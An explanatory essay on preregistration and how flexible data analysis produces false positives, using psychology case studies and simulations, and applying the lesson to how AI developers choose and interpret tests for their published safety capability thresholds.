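# Preregistration as a guard against flexible analysis, and its use for AI safety thresholds

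## What preregistration is and what an AI safety threshold is

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, with a time stamp, before anyone has seen the data. Researchers do this so that the results cannot influence their choice of test. Medical journals have required a form of it for clinical trials since 2005, and psychologists took it up in the decade that followed.

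Companies that build the most capable AI systems also judge test results in which they have a stake. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and many have published capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. Whether a model has reached a threshold depends largely on tests that the company itself chooses and interprets. This raises the question of whether companies should decide which tests to use, and which results would count as crossing the threshold, before they see the results.

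### Testing a hypothesis

Suppose a psychologist's hypothesis is that a short nap helps people remember. Eighteen volunteers each learn two lists of words, one before a nap and one before an equally long quiet rest, and the psychologist counts how many recall more words after the nap. The null hypothesis is that napping makes no difference. If it is true, each volunteer is as likely to do better after the rest as after the nap (leaving ties aside), and the count should vary like the number of heads in eighteen tosses of a fair coin.

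Nine or ten heads would not be surprising. Thirteen or more come up in only 4.8% of such runs, or 12,616 of the 262,144 possible sequences. So if thirteen volunteers do better after the nap, the psychologist can report a p-value of 0.048. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers in many fields reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05 and call the result statistically significant. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) explains that rejecting the null hypothesis at this level is a claim about how likely such data would be if there were nothing to find. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though it is easy to misread it that way.

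The 5% convention limits false positives, which are test results that report an effect where there is none. If naps do nothing, a psychologist who follows the rule will still announce an effect in 4.8% of experiments like this one. The convention doesn't limit false negatives, which are results that miss a real effect. Suppose naps do help, and 70% of people remember more after one. Eighteen volunteers will then yield thirteen or more successes only 53% of the time, so the psychologist will miss the effect in nearly half of all attempts. Requiring only twelve successes would catch more real effects but raise the false positive rate from about 5% to about 12%. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the psychologist needs a larger or better experiment.

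These error rates hold if the psychologist chose the count and the cut-off before looking at the data. Now suppose that only eleven of the eighteen did better after the nap, which is unremarkable (p = 0.24). Going back through the records, the psychologist notices that nine of the volunteers had slept badly the night before, and that eight of those nine did better after the nap. Taken alone, that result has a p-value of 0.02. It even has a sensible explanation, since tired people might well gain most from a nap. But if the good sleepers or the older volunteers had stood out instead, an explanation would have been just as easy to find. The 0.02 is the chance of this particular pattern in this group, but the psychologist would have been struck by any of several patterns. Statisticians call this problem the garden of forking paths, and it can arise without any intent to mislead, as Azevedo and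 Elsherif note in *Garden of forking paths*.

The count over all eighteen volunteers was a confirmatory analysis, meaning one that the researcher planned before seeing the data. The analysis of the bad sleepers was exploratory, because the idea for it came from the data. Nosek and colleagues prefer the words prediction and postdiction for much the same distinction, and they do not rank the two. Researchers find possibilities that nobody had considered by exploring, and the psychologist who noticed something about bad sleepers has a good reason to run a new experiment on them. Presenting an exploratory analysis as confirmatory is harmful because readers will then trust a p-value that no longer means what it appears to mean.

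This does not require dishonesty. People tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Nosek and colleagues argue that a researcher may sincerely misremember what the study was for and come to believe they had predicted the finding all along.

### Preregistration and registered reports

A preregistration is a dated document that shows which analyses the researchers planned. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists its key features: the researchers specify the design and analysis plan, post the plan in a repository where others can find it before they observe the outcomes, and afterwards report all the planned analyses. For the nap study, the plan would name the eighteen volunteers, the comparison of the two word lists and the cut-off of thirteen. The psychologist could still publish the finding about bad sleepers,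 but readers could check the plan and see that the finding was exploratory.

In a registered report, researchers submit the same plan to a journal rather than only to a registry. Reviewers assess the plan before the research begins. *Lessons learned*, an account of one brain-imaging centre's move to open science, explains that if the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees publication once the researchers have collected and analysed the data. The journal therefore commits to publishing the study before anyone knows whether the results will be interesting.

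Preregistration has its roots in medicine, where it addressed the somewhat different problem of selective reporting. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors complained in *Clinical Trial Registration* that researchers and sponsors were choosing which trials to report. Trials that showed a large effect were more likely to be published than those that showed a treatment to be inferior or showed nothing clear, and results that threatened someone's financial interests were especially likely to stay hidden. The evidence doctors read in journals therefore made treatments look better than all the evidence together would have. The committee's eleven member journals announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had entered it in a free public registry by the time the first patients enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling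 after July 1, 2005, and older trials had until September 13 of that year to register.

An acceptable entry had to state the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcome measures, the criteria for admitting patients and the target number of subjects, among other things. It did not have to include a statistical analysis plan, the main thing that preregistration in psychology has added. The editors expected industry to object that registration would cause bureaucratic delay and reveal research plans to competitors. They answered that greater public confidence in research would make up for these drawbacks.

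Psychologists turned to preregistration because, in the years after 2011, researchers repeated a number of published experiments and often failed to find the original effects. In-Mind's *A Perfect Storm*, a psychologist's account of the period, calls these results "flat-out disappointing" and says they prompted several psychologists to start concrete reforms. It describes separating postdiction from prediction as the first fundamental challenge of empirical research. By early 2018, the Association for Psychological Science had described in *Preregistration Becoming the Norm in Psychological Science* how its journals were building preregistration into publishing, and organisations across the social and behavioural sciences had set up registries.

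### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first version of its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, and the threats they most commonly covered were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

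The frameworks started as voluntary promises, and legislators have since built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes their influence on California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it.

For example, in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. Assistance is "counterfactual" only to the extent that it lets a novice do more than they could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of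 people being killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Nobody can test for this directly by letting novices build a weapon, so testers use substitutes. They may work with biologists to write difficult questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices with a related but safer task. Anthropic used both uplift trials and automated tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR. An uplift trial resembles the nap experiment, with the model in place of the nap, and can produce the same errors. Testers could conclude that the model poses a danger it does not (a false positive) or miss a dangerous capability that it has (a false negative). Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability through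 prompts, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless, a source of error that the nap experiment does not have.

OpenAI describes its evaluations as indicating when a model may have reached a threshold, and people then judge whether it has. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards the model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the model is judged "High", OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and tighter security in place before it releases the model outside the company. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. Version 2 called for a halt to further development of such models until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

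OpenAI has already applied the upper level, though in cybersecurity rather than biology. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach the threshold, and it concluded that the model did after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations. Further testing after a first look at the results can therefore move a decision towards caution as well as away from it. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework.

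Anthropic has a similar threshold for biological and chemical weapons but uses a different kind of test. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, where the damage could be catastrophic. Anthropic says it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and acknowledges the drawback that people may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

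Most of the other companies also leave room for judgement. METR describes xAI and Magic as unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by arguing, reasonably, that understanding of these risks is still new and changing. But this means a company can publish a threshold and leave the test for it undecided for years. A word such as "meaningful" does not specify how many novices to recruit, what task to set them, or how large a difference between the groups should count.

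The people who fill in those details usually want a particular result. Nosek and colleagues point out that scientists win jobs, grants and publications more readily with new and positive findings, so their likely error is a false positive. An AI developer usually prefers a negative finding, because a model below the threshold can go on sale with fewer restrictions. Anthropic concedes that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The greater worry with developers is therefore a false negative, which could harm people who had no part in the decision. Both the psychologist with the nap data and the company with a finished model raise the question of what happens when people who want a certain result can still choose the test after seeing the data.

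## How choices made after seeing data produce false findings

The simplest way to produce a false positive is to run a lot of tests. Suppose the psychologist from the nap study measures twenty things, such as word recall, reaction time and mood, and naps affect none of them. Each test still has a 5% chance of coming out significant by luck and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, the chance that every test correctly finds nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each test. For k tests at a significance level of α, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

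1 − (1 − α)^k

At α = 0.05, five tests give 22.6% and twenty give 64%. With fourteen tests, a false positive is already more likely than not.

A reader who knows about all twenty tests can correct for them, usually by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the twenty would need a p-value below 0.0025. But a reader who hears only about mood, the one measure that "worked", can't make that correction. Trying several analyses and reporting those that give the wanted result is called p-hacking.

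### When one test is enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who runs a single test can have the same problem, if different data would have led to a different test.

Say the nap study has equal numbers of good sleepers and bad sleepers, and naps help neither group. The psychologist looks at the data for both groups and tests only the one that looks more promising, at the 5% level. This produces only one p-value. But if the more promising group is always the one with the lower p-value, the test will be significant whenever a test of either group would have been. The psychologist avoids a false positive only if neither group would have given a significant result, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The error rate is therefore 9.75%, the same as if the psychologist had tested both groups and reported the better result.

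If the psychologist had picked the bad sleepers in advance, or picked a group by coin toss, the error rate would have stayed at 5%, because leaving out a group raises the rate only when the data influence which group is left out. A glance at the results is a less reliable guide than a full calculation, so in practice the rate would be between 5% and 9.75%.

Choices made after seeing the data can produce false findings because a p-value depends partly on results that could have occurred but didn't. Calculating it correctly requires knowing how the researcher would have analysed those results too. Gelman and Loken write y for the data, T for the test statistic and φ for all the analysis choices, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. A researcher who settles the choices beforehand computes T(y; φ). One who p-hacks computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best. Gelman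 and Loken think that most researchers compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. When critics raise the problem, these researchers take it as an accusation of p-hacking and reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis.

The number of paths can grow quickly. A reader commenting on Gelman's *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* described a trial of three doses of a drug in which the researchers also record each patient's sex. They notice that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose, and they test that difference. Three doses and two sexes make six groups and fifteen possible pairs, so the researchers have informally made fifteen comparisons. If these were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level by luck would be 54%. The true chance is lower, about 37% in large groups of equal size,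 because the pairs overlap.

### Arm size and shirt colour

Gelman and Loken applied this argument to several papers from leading psychology journals. In one of them, Petersen and colleagues (2013) reported that men's upper-body strength influences their views on redistributing wealth. However, they had measured the men's arm circumference, and two of their three samples were college students. Overall, men with bigger arms were not more opposed to redistribution. The published finding was an interaction, meaning that the strength of one relationship depends on something else. In this case, the association between bigger arms and opposition to redistribution was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status.

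An overall effect would also have been publishable, and Gelman and Loken are sure that the researchers could have explained one in either direction. If that interaction had failed to appear, the researchers could have looked for others, such as a difference between men with and without older siblings. They could also choose whether to adjust for age. In the two student samples, arm size no longer predicted attitudes once the analysis included age.

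The researchers also had choices about the questionnaire. In the American sample, the interaction was not significant on the scale from the Danish study, but it became significant after they dropped two questions. They had a decent reason, since the two questions fitted poorly with the others and described a European style of market intervention that might have sounded odd to Americans. Still, their own supplementary material shows that the data affected the analysis.

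The other case is more contested. Beall and Tracy (2013) asked 100 women on the internet and 24 students what colour shirt they were wearing and when their last period had begun. They reported that women at peak fertility were about three times as likely to be wearing red or pink. Gelman and Loken list the choices that this left open:

- **Colour.** The researchers combined red and pink, but an effect for either colour alone would have fitted their theory that reddish colours signal sexual interest.
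- **Fertile days.** They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as peak fertility, while a US government health website gave days 10 to 17.
- **Comparison days.** They compared the fertile days with all the others. Durante and colleagues, who published a study of the menstrual cycle and voting in the same journal that year, used days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest.
- **Exclusions.** Women within five days of the start of a period were not supposed to take part, but 9 of the 24 students and 22% of the internet sample broke this rule and stayed in the analysis. The researchers excluded 31% of all participants for being too unsure of their dates.
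- **Samples.** They could report the two samples separately, pool them, or treat a difference between students and older women as the finding.

Three ways of treating colour, two sets of fertile days and two comparison periods make twelve possible analyses, and deciding whom to exclude adds more.

Tracy and Beall rejected the criticism, and Gelman (2013) published their reply with his answer in *Response by Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall to my critique*. They wrote that they had set out to test one hypothesis, which had grown out of an earlier paper of theirs. They said they had chosen the fertile days before running any analysis, following previous researchers, and had grouped pink with red because pink is light red. They added that a significant result for any other colour would have counted against them, and that they had reported the results without the more debatable exclusions in endnotes.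 Finally, they calculated the chance of getting a significant result by luck in two independent samples as 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and asked Gelman how much flexibility it would take to turn that into a likely false positive.

Gelman accepted that Beall and Tracy had probably done only one analysis, but thought they could have read many other patterns as support, such as an effect for pink and not red, or in one sample and not the other. Even a preference for white and grey might have fitted, since bland colours set off a pink complexion. Gelman did not calculate the effect of this flexibility, but the formula gives a rough answer. With only five independent comparisons per sample, the chance of a false positive is 22.6% in each sample and 5.1% in both, which is about the conventional 5% threshold. This estimate favours Gelman's argument in one respect, because Beall and Tracy used the same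 colours and days in both samples, which makes two false positives less likely.

Gelman's argument is weakest where it suggests that Beall and Tracy could have reported a result for white or grey instead. As one reader objected, researchers who had plainly set out to study red would have struggled to present that result as a success. The argument is much stronger on which days to count as fertile and which participants to exclude, because the field had no single standard and the researchers did not apply their own rules consistently. Nobody can prove what they would have done with other data, but a dated analysis plan, which they had not made, would have settled much of the argument.

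In *The Impact of Weather on Women's Tendency to Wear Red or Pink*, Tracy and Beall (2014) repeated their earlier survey with 116 women. Of those at high fertility, 11% wore red or pink, against 12% of the others. In the original samples, the figures had been 26% against 8% and 40% against 7%. The new survey had taken place in warmer weather, so they proposed that women use red to look attractive mainly when it is too cold for revealing clothes. They went back to the old data and found a significant effect in February and March but not in April. They described this analysis as post hoc and ran a new experiment to test the explanation. The effect appeared on cold days (18% against 5%, p = 0.03) but not on a warm day.

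The finding did not hold up well in a larger sample. Hone and McCullough (2020), in *Are women more likely to wear red and pink at peak fertility?*, followed the original method closely with 617 women and found no significant effect of fertility (p = 0.30) and no sign that temperature mattered. They then reanalysed the data using photographs of the shirts and a more detailed estimate of fertility. One comparison was barely significant (p = 0.049), but further analysis suggested that the effect occurred on warm days, the opposite of what the weather theory predicted, and they sensibly put little faith in it. They also found that two reasonable methods of deciding which women were at peak fertility classified 27% of them differently, so a choice that looks like a technicality can considerably change the groups being compared.

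### How far the error rate can rise

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used computer simulations to estimate how much ordinary research choices increase the rate of false positives. Their basic experiment had two groups of 20 people, with every score drawn at random from the same distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. They then allowed an imaginary researcher four kinds of choice and simulated each situation 15,000 times. The table gives the share of experiments in which at least one permitted analysis was significant.

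| Freedom allowed | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Sample size: add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Gender: control for it, or look for a different effect in men and women | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Conditions: run three, then compare any two or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
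| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Each freedom on its own roughly doubles the error rate. Adding people after a failed test, for example, is a simple case of looking repeatedly at accumulating data. When no effect exists, a researcher who combines all four freedoms is more likely to find one than to find nothing. Even with a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, that researcher still gets a false positive in more than a fifth of experiments.

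The simple formula overestimates the rate in the first row. If the researcher's three tests were independent, the rate would be 14.3%. The simulated rate is 9.5% because the two measures are correlated and the third test uses their average.

The 60.7% applies to a researcher who studies an effect that does not exist, uses every available freedom and reports any significant result, so it does not estimate how many published findings are false. Simmons and colleagues thought their figures might be too low for such a researcher, since they had left out other common choices, such as which participants to exclude. Attempts to repeat published studies give more direct, though still ambiguous, evidence of how many findings are false. According to the blog Replication Index, Tyner and colleagues (2026) replicated only about half of the significant claims they examined, and some of the failed replications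 may be false negatives.

Simmons and colleagues also produced a false finding with real people. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece included with Windows 7, and asked for their dates of birth. When they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). This was certainly a false positive, because a song can't change a person's date of birth.

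Every statement in that account was true, but it left out a lot. The experiment involved 34 students, some of whom listened to a children's song called "Hot Potato". The students also answered questions about their mothers' ages, their politics and Canadian quarterbacks, among other things, and the researchers could have used any of these answers in the analysis. They checked the results after roughly every ten participants and did not decide in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

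### One data set and twenty-nine teams

In a simulation, the programmer decides how the researcher can vary the analysis. To find out how much real analysts differ, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked them all whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

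The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under in their careers. For each of 146,028 pairs of player and referee, the data listed how many matches the two had shared and how many red cards the player had received. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale. The teams also had details such as each player's position, height and weight. They had to decide which of these to take into account, and how to handle differences in how often referees give red cards.

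The 61 analysts included professors and doctoral students from several disciplines. After a first round, they commented on one another's methods and analysed the data again. Their final odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The teams therefore disagreed more about the effect's size and certainty than about its direction.

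The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Silberzahn and colleagues tested whether the analysts' expertise, their prior expectations or their peers' ratings of their methods explained the spread in results, and none did. P-hacking is also an unlikely explanation, because the analysts had no obvious stake in the answer and knew that others would inspect their work.

Later work on the red-card data has made the result look less alarming, because the question the teams were given was vague. Some teams took it to be about the plain difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Others took it to be about discrimination, which meant first removing differences due to things like a player's position. These two questions can have different correct answers. When researchers settle on the discrimination question and then try hundreds of defensible models,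 the estimates still vary, but over a much narrower range than the 29 teams produced. A vague hypothesis therefore gives researchers flexibility beyond their choice of statistical method, and it may do more than that choice to help someone reach the answer they want.

### Why honesty is no protection

Simmons and colleagues blamed false positives on ambiguity about how best to analyse data and researchers' desire for a significant result. In about 30 articles that measured reaction times, they found that some researchers had discarded responses slower than a fixed cut-off, which ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, while others had used percentages or standard deviations. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher who finds that 2,000 milliseconds gives the clearest result can choose it and sincerely believe it is the best rule. An AI developer testing for a dangerous ability may prefer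 to find nothing, and can just as sincerely choose a rule that makes an effect disappear.

One of Gelman's readers doubted that choices made after seeing data could produce false findings without deliberate searching, arguing that nobody can tell from a spreadsheet which analysis will give a low p-value. Gelman answered with an example. A researcher expects people who score high on one measure to score high on another, and notices a participant who does not. The researcher looks closer, finds that this person also gave what seems to be a joke answer to a different question, and removes them. That is a good reason to remove someone, but the researcher might never have looked closely at a joker whose scores fitted the hypothesis. Over a whole data set, such decisions favour the hypothesis, even though the researcher could defend each one.

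Another reader complained that this was armchair psychoanalysis, which the accused could never disprove. The complaint is fair to the extent that critics cannot show what a particular researcher would have done with different data. Gelman replied that the argument does not depend on anyone's motives. A researcher who offers a p-value as evidence makes a claim about what would have happened with other data, and it is reasonable to ask for some support for it.

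Disclosing which analyses were run is therefore only a partial remedy. Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors list every variable and condition in a study, report results with and without exclusions and adjustments, and decide before starting when to stop collecting data. If the Beatles experiment had followed those rules, its flaws would have been obvious at once. The rules help less when a researcher ran only one analysis but would have run a different one had the data been different, because there is no second analysis to disclose. Gelman, in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, made the same objection to an American Statistical Association statement that asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they conducted and which ones.

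Researchers still need to explore their data. A statistician who commented on Gelman's blog recalled a study of tumours in which the results depended strongly on which day of the week the biopsy took place. Nobody would have planned to test for that, but the effect was real, because the laboratory left Friday's samples in the freezer until Monday and the extra time affected them. Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. Where new data are easy to collect, they recommend exploring first and then running a second experiment with a fixed protocol.

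Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, statistically significant effect in a study of political attitudes and visual perception, which had a respectable theory behind it. Instead of publishing the result, they fixed the procedure and analysis and repeated the experiment with a new sample, large enough to have a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The second experiment found no statistically significant effect (p = 0.59).

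## What a preregistration fixes and why that should help

Researchers who want to settle an analysis in advance have to describe it exactly enough that two people with the same plan and data would reach the same result. This is hard because a sentence can look precise and still leave a choice open.

### The parts of a plan

The table shows how the psychologist from the nap study might write each part of a plan, first loosely and then precisely enough to leave no choice open.

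| Part | Vague wording | Wording that closes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Napping affects memory. | People recall more words from a list they learned before a nap than from one they learned before a quiet rest of the same length. |
| Primary outcome | Memory performance | The number of words, out of 30, that a volunteer writes down correctly in five minutes, starting half an hour after the nap or rest ends. |
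| Sample size and stopping rule | About twenty volunteers | We will stop when eighteen eligible volunteers have completed both sessions, and we will not compare any scores before then. |
| Exclusions | We will remove unusable data. | We will replace anyone who misses a session or who sleeps for less than ten minutes of the nap, according to the sleep monitor. We will exclude nobody else. |
| Statistical model | We will compare recall after naps and after rest. | We will count the volunteers who recalled more after the nap, treating ties as failures, and compare the count with eighteen tosses of a fair coin. |
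| Decision rule | We will see whether the results support the hypothesis. | We will conclude that naps help if the count is thirteen or more. Otherwise we will report that we found no effect, which does not show that there is none. |

The vague hypothesis leaves the direction open. If thirteen or more volunteers did better after the rest, the psychologist could report that napping harms memory. Each direction has a 4.8% chance of reaching thirteen by luck, so the false positive rate would be 9.6%. A psychologist who cares about both directions can put both in the plan, but should then raise the cut-off to fourteen, which gives a combined rate of 3.1%.

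Registering a prediction does not by itself prevent flexible analysis. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates registering a prediction, which clarifies how researchers arrived at a hypothesis, from registering an analysis plan, which clarifies how they produced the evidence. A psychologist who registered only the prediction that naps improve recall could still try several measures of recall and report the best one. Naming a primary outcome prevents this because only that outcome decides whether the study counts as a success, no matter how many others the psychologist measures.

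A stopping rule can be a schedule rather than a fixed number of people. Willroth and Atherton (2024), in *Best Laid Plans*, surveyed editors of psychology journals about preregistration and registered their own survey first. They planned to keep it open for a week and, if they had fewer than 100 responses, to send a reminder and wait three more days. Only 44 of the 170 editors they emailed agreed to take part, but the survey still closed on schedule. They had also registered numerical exclusion rules, under which they dropped four people who completed less than 10% of the survey and six who spent less than two minutes on it.

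One of their earlier plans was carefully worded but still left a gap. They wanted to know whether living in a rural area predicts personality and well-being, and they registered exactly how they would sort official rurality codes into three groups. But they did not say whether the model should treat the groups as separate categories or as points on a scale. The first author ran the analysis with a scale before realising that the team had meant to use categories. Both versions gave the same pattern of significant results, so the mistake did little harm. Willroth and Atherton recommend writing the analysis code in advance and, where possible, running it on simulated data, since nobody can run a model without making this kind of choice.

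The decision rule is most useful when the result is disappointing. Without one, a psychologist who gets eleven successes out of eighteen can describe them as a promising trend. The rule should also state what a negative result would mean. A study of eighteen volunteers would miss a real benefit to 70% of people nearly half the time, so a count of twelve would leave it unclear whether naps work. To conclude that naps make no important difference, the psychologist would have to state the smallest effect that matters and recruit enough people to detect it. To miss a 70% effect only one time in twenty, the psychologist would need more than sixty volunteers. This part of the plan matters a great deal to anyone hoping to show that something is absent, such as a dangerous ability in an AI model.

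### Time stamps and deviations

A plan on the psychologist's own computer proves little, because the psychologist could edit it later. A registry keeps a dated copy that outsiders can check. University of Oslo Library (2022) lists separate registries for clinical trials, animal research and the social sciences. According to PsychArchives' *Update your preregistration* page, researchers can change a plan if they have not yet had access to the data. The new version gets its own time stamp, and the old one stays in the record.

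The time stamp shows when researchers filed the plan but not what data they had already seen. *Preregistration as a guide to reproducibility and scientific competence* (2016) therefore uses three terms. Researchers preregister a study if they file the plan before collecting data, coregister it if they have started collecting data but not analysing it, and postregister it if they have begun the analysis. Outsiders usually have to take the researchers' word for which term applies. An archive that releases data only on application, such as UK Biobank, can provide better evidence because it has a record of when it granted access.

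A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the researchers did or reported. Some deviations are improvements. If the sleep monitor breaks one night, the psychologist cannot apply the exclusion rule and has to do something else. Lakens's *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) includes missing information and failed assumptions among the legitimate reasons to deviate, and asks researchers to consider whether a change makes the conclusion more valid and whether it makes a false conclusion easier to reach. A change can do both. For example, removing a few absurd scores may improve an analysis, but a researcher who thinks of it only after the planned test has failed also gets a second chance at a significant result.

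Willroth and Atherton offer a standard table for reporting deviations. For each deviation, researchers quote the original wording, describe what they did instead and why, and say how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. They also state when the change happened, on a scale from before data collection to after they knew the results of the planned analysis. In one of their own examples, Willroth and Atherton had planned to divide ages by ten so that the results would describe change per decade, but they did not, which changed only the units. For more serious changes, they advise researchers to report the planned analysis alongside the new one.

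Editors in the survey viewed disclosed deviations much more favorably than hidden ones, though researchers may fear that admitting a deviation will count against them. The 34 editors left in the survey rated how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Deviations that researchers disclosed and explained averaged 3.3, while those that researchers hid and reviewers discovered averaged 1.3.

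### Flexibility written in advance

Researchers can avoid some deviations by planning for them. Student's t-test, a common way to compare two averages, assumes that scores vary equally in both groups, while Welch's version does not. Researchers could therefore plan to use Welch's test if the variance in one group is more than twice that in the other, and Student's test otherwise. Willroth and Atherton recommend such decision trees for problems that researchers can foresee.

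A branch in the analysis can still raise the false positive rate after a researcher registers it. Suppose the psychologist registers a plan to test either the good sleepers or the bad sleepers, whichever group seems to benefit more. The false positive rate can still reach 9.75%, as it did when the psychologist made the same choice without a plan. But readers can now see the branch, and the psychologist can correct for it. Rubin, a psychologist who has written several critiques of preregistration, proposed in 2017 that researchers halve the significance level when there is one two-way branch. Testing at 2.5% instead of 5% would lower the rate in this example to 4.9%.

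Looking at results before a study ends requires a similar correction. Medical researchers have good reasons to look early, since a trial should stop once the treatment clearly works or clearly harms people. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and researchers collect data in five equal batches, running a two-sided test on all the data so far after each batch. The middle column of the table shows what happens if they stop as soon as p falls below 0.05.

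| Look | Chance of a false positive by this point, testing at 5% each time | p-value needed under O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.041 |

The final rate is lower than the 22.6% for five independent tests because each look includes all the earlier data, so the tests tend to give the same result.

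The right-hand column shows a correction that the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979. It can be pictured as a limit on a running total that rises whenever a result favours the treatment and falls whenever one favours the control. If the treatment does nothing, the total moves up and down at random. Researchers who look only once, at the end, check whether the total is further from zero than it would be in 95% of such trials. Researchers who look five times give the total five chances to pass the limit by luck, so they need to set the limit slightly further from zero. O'Brien and Fleming kept this limit the same at every look. Early in the trial, the total includes few results, so only extraordinarily one-sided results can reach the limit.

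In the usual notation, z is the observed difference divided by its standard error, and a single two-sided test at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.96 in either direction. With K planned looks, the O'Brien-Fleming rule is to stop at look k if z is at least

C × √(K/k)

in either direction, where C is the number that makes the total false positive rate 5%. For five looks, C is 2.04. The researchers need a z of 4.56 at the first look but only 2.04 at the last, barely more than if they had never looked early. The price is that a final p-value of 0.045 no longer counts as significant, and that the trial needs about 3% more participants to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. C depends on how many looks the researchers planned, so they cannot apply the rule honestly to looks they have improvised.

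### Held-out data, blinding and specification curves

Researchers who know too little to write a good plan can instead limit the influence of results on their analysis by dividing their data at random, exploring one part freely and setting the other aside. Once they find a promising pattern, they test it once on the held-out part. This lets them learn from real data before committing themselves, but it makes real effects easier to miss in small studies. If the psychologist explored the results of nine volunteers and held out the other nine, at least eight of those nine would have to do better after the nap for the result to be significant. If 70% of people benefit, the chance of a significant result is 20%, compared with 53% for the full eighteen. The protection also lasts for only one test, because researchers who revise a failed hypothesis and try again on the same held-out data are back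 to running several tests.

In a blinded analysis, researchers work with all the data but cannot see which way the results point. For the nap study, an assistant could label each volunteer's two scores A and B at random and keep the key. The psychologist could see how far apart the scores were and decide how to handle strange values without knowing which decisions would favour naps, and would get the key after fixing the analysis. If naps do nothing, every difference is as likely to favour napping as resting, whatever its size, so choices based on size alone do not raise the false positive rate. Blinding makes it easier to deal with surprises in the data than a plan does, but it depends on someone keeping the key secret, and it does not stop researchers from running further analyses once they have seen the answer.

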